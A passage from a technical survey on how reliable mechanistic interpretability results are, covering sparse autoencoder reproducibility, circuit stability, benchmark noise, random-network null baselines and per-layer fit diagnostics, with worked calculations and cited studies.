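data points. For three directions out of 16, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800, while the experiment used 50,000. For an SAE with thousands of latents, the number is far larger than any dataset. Fewer points may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that, and Song and colleagues treat a high PW-MCC on a real language model as evidence of consistency and not as a guarantee.

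A good SAE can fail the agreement check when it has the wrong number of latents. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, recovery was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same direction and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 directions, recovery was 0.75 and PW-MCC was 0.60.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about high scores than it seems, because Song and colleagues built the data as sums of a few directions, which is exactly what an SAE assumes. If a language model encodes some of its information in another way, every run will share the SAE's mistaken assumption, and agreement between runs will not reveal it.

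### Circuits from resampled prompts

Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard index:

*J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one*

Suppose two runs each return a circuit of ten connections, and the circuits share six. The union contains 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 connections, so *J* is 6/14, or 0.43, although each circuit contains 60% of the other. If they share nine, *J* is 9/11, or 0.82. Differences in size also lower the index. If a circuit of ten connections lies within a circuit of 100, *J* is only 0.10.

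Two circuits of *k* connections each, drawn at random from a network with *N* connections, have a *J* of about *k* / (2*N* − *k*). For 200 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, this is 0.003, which is so low that a circuit can overlap with its rerun far more than expected by chance and still differ from it in most connections.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the particular prompts in a dataset. They used the bootstrap, which creates a new dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original until the new one is equally large. The same prompt can be drawn more than once, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Méloux and colleagues made 100 such datasets for each task and ran the whole circuit discovery procedure on each.

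Across three language models and three tasks, the average *J* between the resulting circuits was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Newly generated prompts gave 0.79 and reworded prompts 0.80, but the 0.80 excludes the subject-verb agreement task, whose prompts they did not reword.

The instability begins with the effects of single connections, which vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. Gradient estimates of the same effects varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

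Averaging over prompts ought to remove most of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But circuit discovery then keeps the connections with the highest scores and drops the rest, so a 5% change in scores can change which connections near the cut-off are kept. More data should help. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that, in a vision model, the overlap between repeated runs rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 images.

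A better estimate of each connection's effect helps too. The most common method moves the input in small steps from one prompt to its counterpart (say, from a singular to a plural subject) and computes

*score = total change in the activation × average gradient over the steps*

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace this with

*score = sum over the steps of (gradient at the step × change in the activation during the step)*

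The common method and the revised score differ when the activation changes unevenly across steps. If nearly all of the change happens in one step, the gradient at that step should count most, but the common method gives it no more weight than any other. Across new samples of prompts, the circuits found with the revised score overlapped with each other at least as much as those found with the common method, at similar faithfulness.

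### Circuits under other defensible settings

Changes in settings can have much larger effects. Méloux and colleagues used a task called Greater-Than, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year than the one given. When they changed how the method combined scores and what it substituted for the removed activations, the circuit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a *J* of 0.086 with the typical circuit. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so they must have shared three (3/35 = 0.086). On indirect object identification, where the model works out which of two people received something, a different gradient estimate gave a *J* of 0.071, or one shared connection out of 14. A few connections can change the index a lot when circuits are this small, but it is hard to call these the same circuit.

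*Explanation Multiplicity* tried 15,840 combinations of settings on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, all based on published code and fixed in advance. Of these, 7,561 returned a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The overlap was low partly because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. But they also gave incompatible accounts of where the model performs the task, with 48% lying mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late layers. Among circuits of equal size, two analyses still disagreed about the location 27% of the time.

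The random sample of prompts was the least important choice in that study. On a description that covered both location and size, two analyses disagreed 73.2% of the time. Holding the sample fixed lowered this to 73.1%, while holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered it to 59.4%. The study covers only one task and one small model, but it suggests that changing only the seed is a poor test of a circuit.

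A researcher can report how often each connection appears instead of choosing one circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this across a family of settings and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. The frequencies depend on which settings the researcher included. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component only if its probability of inclusion is above a threshold. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the overlap between seeds stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. This is useful for anyone who wants a reproducible circuit, but the overlap is now a weak test because the method leaves out the components that would have varied.

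### Noise in the scores

Researchers also compare analyses by their scores, which can change even when the analysis does not. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested one Gemma Scope SAE with six quality tests from SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs. Chanin ran each test five times on that SAE with different seeds, so any spread in a test's scores was noise.

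From that spread, Chanin derives the smallest difference between two SAEs that a researcher should take seriously. If one run of a test has variance *σ*², the difference between two independent runs has variance 2*σ*². Five runs give only a rough estimate, *s*, of the standard deviation, so the usual 95% multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.776:

*minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s*

| Test | Mean score | *s* | Minimum reliable difference |
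| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify texts using five latents (sae-probes) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Predict a latent's activity from a description | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Remove a spurious correlation by disabling 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Disrupt one category and not others by disabling 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A gap of 0.005 on sae-probes is therefore no reason to prefer one SAE to another. On the last test, the minimum reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold, to about 2.3 *s* for three runs and 1.5 *s* for five. (Chanin gives 1.6 *s* and 1.0 *s*, but these figures leave out the √2 in the paper's own formula.)

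This threshold accounts for noise in the test but not for random variation between training runs. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 scores. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who had trained each variant once would have picked the best one more or less at random.

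Autointerpretability scores have a further problem. To compute them, one language model describes a latent in words after seeing texts that activate it, and another tries to predict the latent's activity from the description. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated this with different text collections, different random draws of examples, different describing models and reworded descriptions. For each change, they computed the intraclass correlation:

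*ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)*

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is near 1 if each latent's score stays about the same from run to run, and near 0 if the scores vary so much between runs that they barely distinguish one latent from another. For one common score, the correlation between predicted and actual activity, changing only the example texts gave an ICC of −0.02 on Pythia-160M. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no consistency.) The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the description had much less effect, with an ICC of 0.86.

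The descriptions stayed similar even when the scores varied widely, so a researcher who checked only the wording would have missed the problem. So would one who checked only the average score, because averaging over many latents cancels most of the noise. If each latent's score varied independently by 0.12, the mean of 1,000 latents would vary by only about 0.004. This probably explains why Chanin found the average score so repeatable while van der Ben and colleagues found individual scores so unreliable.

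Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new random draws as a basic check. They suggest caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap among the top latents is less than twice the level expected by chance. They treat passing this check as a minimum condition for comparing SAEs.

### Stable errors and unstable descriptions

Repeating an analysis with new seeds does not expose a bias built into the method. Chanin shuffled the output directions of an SAE so that each latent wrote a direction belonging to another, which ruins the SAE as a description of the activations. Three of the six tests still gave almost exactly the same scores. One of them, sae-probes, was among the most repeatable tests and stayed at 0.881. These three tests depend only on when the latents are active, so rerunning them would not have exposed the fault.

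With circuits, too, the most stable results can be among the least faithful. Across the settings that Méloux and colleagues tried on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the subject-verb agreement circuits were much more alike than those for the other two tasks, and each had a *J* of at least 0.53 with the typical circuit. Yet their output differed from the full model's on 73% to 76% of prompts. The Greater-Than circuits varied far more, but all except one matched the model's output on about 80% of prompts.

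The opposite mistake is to dismiss an analysis because its parts change. Rotating three perpendicular directions together by 60 degrees around the diagonal between them gives three new directions, and the highest cosine between an old direction and a new one is 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.7, none of the original three counts as found again. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and any activation in that space is a weighted sum of the directions in either set.

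Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in real SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared the latents that almost always reappeared with those that almost never did. Removing the unstable latents did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when they removed four for every stable one to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. Yet the unstable latents in one run spanned nearly the same space as those in another.

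Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to show how this could happen. They generated activations from 80 unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but the 20 were recovered only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found similar planes. This shows that a stable space can produce unstable latents, but not that it always does in a language model. The space of unstable latents in GPT-2 is also large, roughly 60% of the available dimensions by one measure, so finding it again in another run is not very specific evidence about any one latent.

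An unstable circuit can have a stable effect. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits from Gemma 2 2B to build steering vectors. With a new sample of examples, the connections had a *J* of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the steering vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The method averages the directions of many latents, so the vector hardly depends on which connections are in the circuit. This stability is useful for steering the model, but it is weak evidence for the circuit as an explanation, because a partly wrong circuit could yield nearly the same vector.

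Sometimes a result changes with the data because the network processes different inputs differently. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. If the model handles the two kinds of sentence differently, a single stable circuit for "subject-verb agreement" would be the wrong answer, and averaging over more prompts would hide the difference.

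To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare what the conflicting circuits do as well as which parts they contain. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the circuits' functional agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Different descriptions of one mechanism therefore could not explain the instability there, although they could in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

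## Running the same analysis where there is nothing to find

A researcher can look for errors that every rerun repeats by running the same analysis on a null baseline, much as econometricians run placebo tests. If the analysis finds the same structure in the baseline, finding it in the real network is poor evidence that the network has it.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain as significant predictors of the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the error to multiple comparisons. With a 5% threshold, a test for an effect that doesn't exist comes out positive 5% of the time, so a thousand independent tests give about 50 false positives. The simplest remedy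 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a thousand tests, it lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.005%.

The same paper recreates the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, using random weights. The researchers averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. They then correlated each layer's principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the network had not been trained. They were weak, and a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

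A linear probe on the same random activations also classified the sentences better than chance. The correction doesn't help here because the effect is real. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews. It would be a mistake to conclude from the probe's accuracy that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

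### Comparing a score with repeated nulls

The remedy for these harder cases is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing.

1. Choose a test statistic *T*, a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Run the analysis on the real network and record *T*.
3. Build *B* null networks and run the whole analysis on each, including any search for the best layer or latent.
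4. Compute

*p = (1 + number of nulls that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)*

If the real network were drawn from the same distribution as the nulls, each of the *B* + 1 networks would be equally likely to rank first. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(*B* + 1), so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 nulls.

In an invented example, a probe is right 80% of the time on a trained network. On 20 random networks it averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and never reaches 80%. Then *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, and the effect size is (80 − 75)/2, or 2.5 standard deviations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe gets 25 of its 30 points above chance without any training of the network. If two of the random networks had reached 80%, *p* would have been 3/21, or 0.14.

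If a researcher tests all 12 layers of a network, multiple comparisons become a problem again, and the corrected threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. A p-value that low requires at least 239 nulls, so 20 are not enough.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three published kinds of probe, with 100 nulls each. For sentiment, the probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than on random networks at any layer, though the advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, the probes did better than on random networks only at the middle layers, presumably because the word itself usually reveals its part of speech and random layers don't erase the word.

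The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The embeddings, the tokens' vectors before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variance in location. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised the layers, the explained variance fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers finished about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so the model learns something about geography beyond its embeddings, but the improvement in variance explained was slight. Random networks can resemble one another so closely that a small difference amounts to many standard deviations, so a researcher should report both the improvement in variance explained and the number of standard deviations.

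### Which null to use

| Null | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Fully random weights | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Did the layers learn anything that the embeddings lack? |
| One re-initialised block of layers | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Shuffled labels | Would the method find this if inputs and labels were unrelated? |
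| Random rotation of the activations | Does the result depend on the particular directions that the network uses? |
| Frozen random dictionary | Does an SAE's score depend on the directions it learned? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Did the structure appear only later in training? |

A null is informative only if it removes the structure the claim is about. A random rotation of the activations mixes the neurons together, so it is a good null for a claim about single neurons. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the retrained probe rotates too and scores the same.

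Running time also matters. A rotation or a re-initialised block takes about as long as running the network once, and shuffling a probe's labels takes even less time. Frozen dictionaries take much longer because each one requires training a new SAE.

### Saliency maps from random networks

Random networks became a standard check on explanations after Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, gave almost the same map throughout, even when no trained weights were left.

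They also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of those labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. If an explanation of a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM changed substantially in both tests.

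Some results depended on the test statistic. One method computes

*score of a pixel = value of the pixel × gradient at the pixel*

In an image of a digit, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the weights are, and the outline of the digit always shows. On a photograph of a bird, the maps from this method still looked like the bird after several stages of randomisation. Their absolute values stayed correlated with those of the original map, but the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the classification, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone comparing the maps by eye would therefore have judged the method differently from someone using the signed correlation.

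An edge detector, which uses no network, also produced maps much like those of the failing methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. The test is far from sufficient, because a method that used the weights only to seed random noise would produce a completely new map for every network and so pass without explaining anything.

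### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix at random with the same mean and variance as the original. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if that token had appeared before.

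They computed autointerpretability scores for 100 latents per SAE. In their version of the test, a language model used a latent's description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were those on which the latent was active. The score is the probability that a correctly marked text ranks above a wrongly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Latents from random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones in many settings, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was clearer in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Reconstruction measures were often similar too, so a researcher with only these figures could not have told which transformer had been trained.

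The descriptions of the random models' latents were not necessarily wrong. In a random version of the largest model, one latent was most active on the word "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. That is a fair account of a trivial pattern. Random networks are not empty, because they carry structure from their inputs. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, *x = Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. A random weight matrix *W* turns it into

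*Wx = (WD)z*

The directions have changed but *z* is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random MLPs also preserve or even increase this sparsity. They leave open which effect explains the results on transformers.

They also found a statistic that separates the networks. For each latent, let *p(t)* be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t* in its most activating texts. The entropy is

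*H = −sum over tokens of p(t) × log₂ p(t)*

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as it should if later layers encode more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Entropy alone would be a bad measure of quality, since the noise control had consistently high entropy. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Counting those latents would be a better test than averaging the scores.

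Some earlier results differ. Another team found that interpretability scores distinguished between random and trained single-layer transformers, and SAEs recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a rare word often stands for a rare concept. A knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) isn't necessarily rare in the same way, so a random network is less likely to preserve it in a form that an SAE can find.

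### Frozen dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Before that, they tested SAEs on synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data with the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

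When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in language models, all four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variance and came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

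An SAE can fit this well with the wrong directions because, with 3,200 directions to choose from in only 100 dimensions, a combination of 20 can come close to almost any vector, whatever the directions are. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because it allows exactly 20 latents per data point, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, which leaves more room for other solutions.

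One experiment on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps the latents' output directions at their random starting values and trains the rest of the SAE. The soft-frozen decoder also trains the directions, but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. The frozen encoder keeps the random vectors that determine when each latent is active and trains the thresholds and output directions.

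They then ran the usual tests. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it classifies new texts. Causal editing copies latent values from, say, "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its inhabitants speaking French. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the results were:

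| Test | Trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's main results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baselines' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their editing score from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline did as well on both. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is a little too strong. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across two language models, two kinds of SAE and five baselines, and was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

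Even so, the gaps are small. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the frozen decoder, with random output directions, achieved 0.19 of the trained SAE's 0.22 advantage over guessing. Choosing the best latent probably explains part of this. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, and some of them will track almost any property by luck, which is the same problem as in the salmon study. Korznikov and colleagues add that they are criticizing the tests, not passing a verdict on SAEs.

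The soft-frozen decoder is a less convincing null than the other two. A cosine of 0.8 sounds like hardly any movement, but it allows

*new direction = 0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × any perpendicular direction*

so a latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction that matters to the network. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting within 0.8 of a given feature is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰, which excludes a close match but leaves room for substantial learning. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, lowered editing only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. This is better evidence than the headline comparison that the tests reward something other than finding the right directions.

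When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active. Sparse probing uses only that information, so the good probing score with a frozen decoder doesn't show that the SAE learned nothing.

Each SAE takes about 12 hours of computing time on one high-end chip, so 20 nulls would take ten days. Korznikov and colleagues used three seeds per baseline, so the ranking formula above could not have given a p-value below 1/4. They used t-tests instead, which need fewer runs but assume that scores roughly follow a bell curve.

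### Alignments that fit random networks

Tests that intervene on the network are less prone to false findings than probes or descriptions, but they can also find structure in random networks. One such test is causal abstraction, the step-swapping comparison that two different algorithms for XOR passed. For example, the sentence "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to" should end with "Ann". An algorithm could first decide whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and then name the other one. If a researcher replaces the result of the first step with its value from a sentence in which the first person gives, the algorithm outputs "Bob". A network that implements this algorithm should also output "Bob" after a corresponding replacement in its activations. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements after which the network and the algorithm agree.

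The researcher has to find where the network stores the result of the first step. An alignment map *φ* rewrites an activation *h* in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold that result. The intervention takes those coordinates from the activation *h′* in the other sentence and converts everything back:

*new h = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h′))*

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, and train the map to make the network agree with the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the map *φ* be an invertible neural network. With this map, Pythia models with random weights agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time on the task of naming the recipient, even though a random model can't perform that task. In a small network for comparing pairs of vectors, also with random weights, the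 most complex maps produced over 80% agreement.

They also proved that a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, under a few conditions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same activations and that each possible output has an activation that produces it. Roughly, the map itself can then identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer and construct an activation that makes the network give that answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older worry in philosophy that, if implementation is defined loosely enough, everything implements every computation. Causal requirements meant to prevent this don't do so if any map is allowed.

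One of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the small network stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the neural network they used as a map was not powerful enough. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the results on random models are an experimental finding outside its scope.

Testing on new sentences was not enough to expose the problem, because the non-linear maps also worked on sentences they had not seen in training. They failed only when the new sentences used new names. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own as it trained. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that the linear maps are therefore the right ones. If a network stores some information non-linearly, a linear map will miss it.

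### Nulls that are too easy or too hard to beat

Heap and colleagues reasonably call the usual SAE measures useful but insufficient. If random and trained networks score equally well, a good score is little or no evidence that the latents reflect learning (the likelihood ratio is about 1). The same measure can still help identify a bad SAE, since the latents from the noise control scored near chance.

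A null that is too weak makes an analysis look better than it is. Guessing is the usual example, but random weights can also be too weak. In the experiments by Heap and colleagues, the untrained model resembled the trained model less than the versions with redrawn weights did, especially in how strongly the latents were active. They suspect the reason is that training changes the overall size of the weights, and redrawing keeps the trained size. An analysis that beat only the untrained model might have detected nothing more than larger weights.

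A null can also be so strong that a correct analysis fails to beat it. Pythia-1b, for example, had mastered verb agreement by an early checkpoint. A probe for grammatical number might do as well on that checkpoint as on the finished model, and a researcher who used the checkpoint as a null would dismiss a correct result. Comparing the two would help show when the model learned grammatical number, but it would not be a useful test of whether the model learned it at all.

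## Reading sparsity and error figures layer by layer

An analysis of a whole transformer usually consists of a separate fit for each layer, and a few fits can fail while the average looks fine. A table with one row per layer makes these failures easier to see. The table takes little extra work because training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder already produces most of the figures.

| Figure | Definition | What to hold fixed when comparing layers |
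| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Average number of latents active on one token | Number of latents |
| Dead latents | Share of latents never active on a sample of text | Size of the sample |
| Unexplained variance | Squared error divided by the activations' squared distance from their mean | L0 and the way of averaging |
| Influence through errors | Share of the output that an attribution graph traces back to this layer's reconstruction errors | L0 and prompts |
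| Circuit edges | Total weight of the edges that start in this layer | Kind of transcoder |

The unexplained variance can depend heavily on how it is averaged. Suppose two batches of text each have a squared error of 1, and their variances are 1 and 100. Averaging the two ratios of error to variance gives an unexplained variance of 50.5%, while dividing the total error by the total variance gives about 2%. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, found that the two calculations disagreed substantially for their transcoders and chose to average over batches.

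### A break between layers

Wagle and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents for each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-chat. At first, the transcoder for layer 0 collapsed to an L0 of 2.7, with 99.29% of its latents dead, leaving 29 to describe the whole layer. They report that setting the sparsity penalty to zero revived the latents without harming the fit. Llama-2 itself had not changed, so the collapse was a fault in the transcoder's training.

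Their account of the final transcoders is inconsistent, however. In the text they put unexplained variance below 2% in every layer, but their table has much higher values, and a note to it says that the penalty was the same in all layers. The table also covers Pythia-6.9B, with the same training budget. Some of its rows are:

| Layer | Llama-2 L0 | Llama-2 unexplained variance | Pythia L0 | Pythia unexplained variance |
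| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 72.1 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 179.4 | 0.0% | 116.5 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 78.8% | 137.3 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 56.0% | 153.9 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 38.1 | 11.5% | 173.6 | 1.4% |
| 31 | 1,376.3 | 0.2% | 771.5 | 0.0% |

For Llama-2, the transcoders at layers 0 and 3 have nearly the same L0, but one leaves 2.5% of the variance unexplained and the other leaves 79%. Neither L0 nor the share of dead latents, which is 0.0% in every layer of this table, would have revealed the bad fit.

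A sharp change between layers can also be real. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. When they gave every layer ten active latents per token, unexplained variance exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19, compared with roughly 5–12% in the earliest layers and less than 4% in the last. In another version, they fixed only the total, at 360, and let training divide it among the layers. Layer 16 then received 14.36 latents per token and the last layer 0.90. Latents in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers, so earlier latents contributed to the last layer's reconstruction, and its L0 of 0.90 is not evidence of a collapse. A transcoder with a different sparsity rule, JumpReLU, also used the most latents in layer 16, which suggests that the peak comes from the network.

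In other networks, error varies across layers in different ways. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that, in two separate hospital datasets, explained variance in a model of patient records fell from nearly 100% at the input to a low at layer 6, then partly recovered. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that explained variance in a model of gene activity declined slowly, from 85% at layers 3 and 4 to 77% at layer 17. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) found that the sparse replacements for attention in a chess model fitted worst in the middle layers.

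Nobody appears to have validated a threshold for any of these figures, such as a share of dead latents above which a layer's analysis is unreliable. A researcher who finds a break in the pattern across layers therefore has to investigate it, most directly by retraining the layer where it occurs and its neighbours.

1. Change only the seed. If the break disappears, it was an accident of one run.
2. Try several penalties, or a TopK version, which has no sparsity penalty. If the break disappears, the penalty probably caused it.
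3. Train on different text. If the break moves or disappears, it depends on the data.

Surviving the first step is weak evidence that a break comes from the network, because an overly strong penalty will kill latents under every seed. A break that stays in the same layer through all three steps is probably a property of the network, although it could still come from the sparse form that all the runs share.

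Leaving out badly fitted layers can change a study's conclusion. Wagle and colleagues compared attribution graphs for harmless prompts and jailbreak attempts, and measured how much the strongest paths changed. The correlation between this measure and attack success was 0.461 over layers 0 to 5, but fell to 0.213 over layers 0 to 15 and was no longer significant. They attribute the drop to poor fits in the added layers. That may be right, but their table shows that layers 3 and 5, which the first analysis included, were also badly fitted. With only four successful attacks among 30 prompt pairs, neither correlation is strong evidence.

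### When a lower L0 produces the wrong latents

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting error against L0 and preferring the one with the lowest error at a given L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this can favour an SAE with the wrong latents.

As an example, consider two perpendicular features of length 1. Only the first is present on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the rest. The true L0 is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per token. If its latents are the true features, it perfectly reconstructs tokens that have one feature, but misses one feature on tokens that have both, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

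Now turn the first latent halfway towards the second feature. It fits tokens with both features exactly. On tokens with only the first feature, the best it can do is

*½ × (first feature + second feature)*

which has a squared error of ½. The average error falls to 0.4 × ½ = 0.2, so mixing the features has halved it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that in a setting like this one, the true latents are not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training will move an SAE away from them even if it starts there. In a toy model with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and the latents for those four all mixed in some of that feature. When they made the correlations negative, the latents mixed in a negative amount of it, and when they removed the correlations, there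 was no mixing.

They then built a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between them by error and sparsity would have rejected the SAE with the right directions.

Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged every latent. When the researchers started with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE ended with the right features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. It is therefore safer to start too high than too low when the right L0 is uncertain.

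### Similarity between decoder directions

In a real network nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. Suppose two latents represent perpendicular features, so that their cosine is 0. If each also picks up 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine rises to

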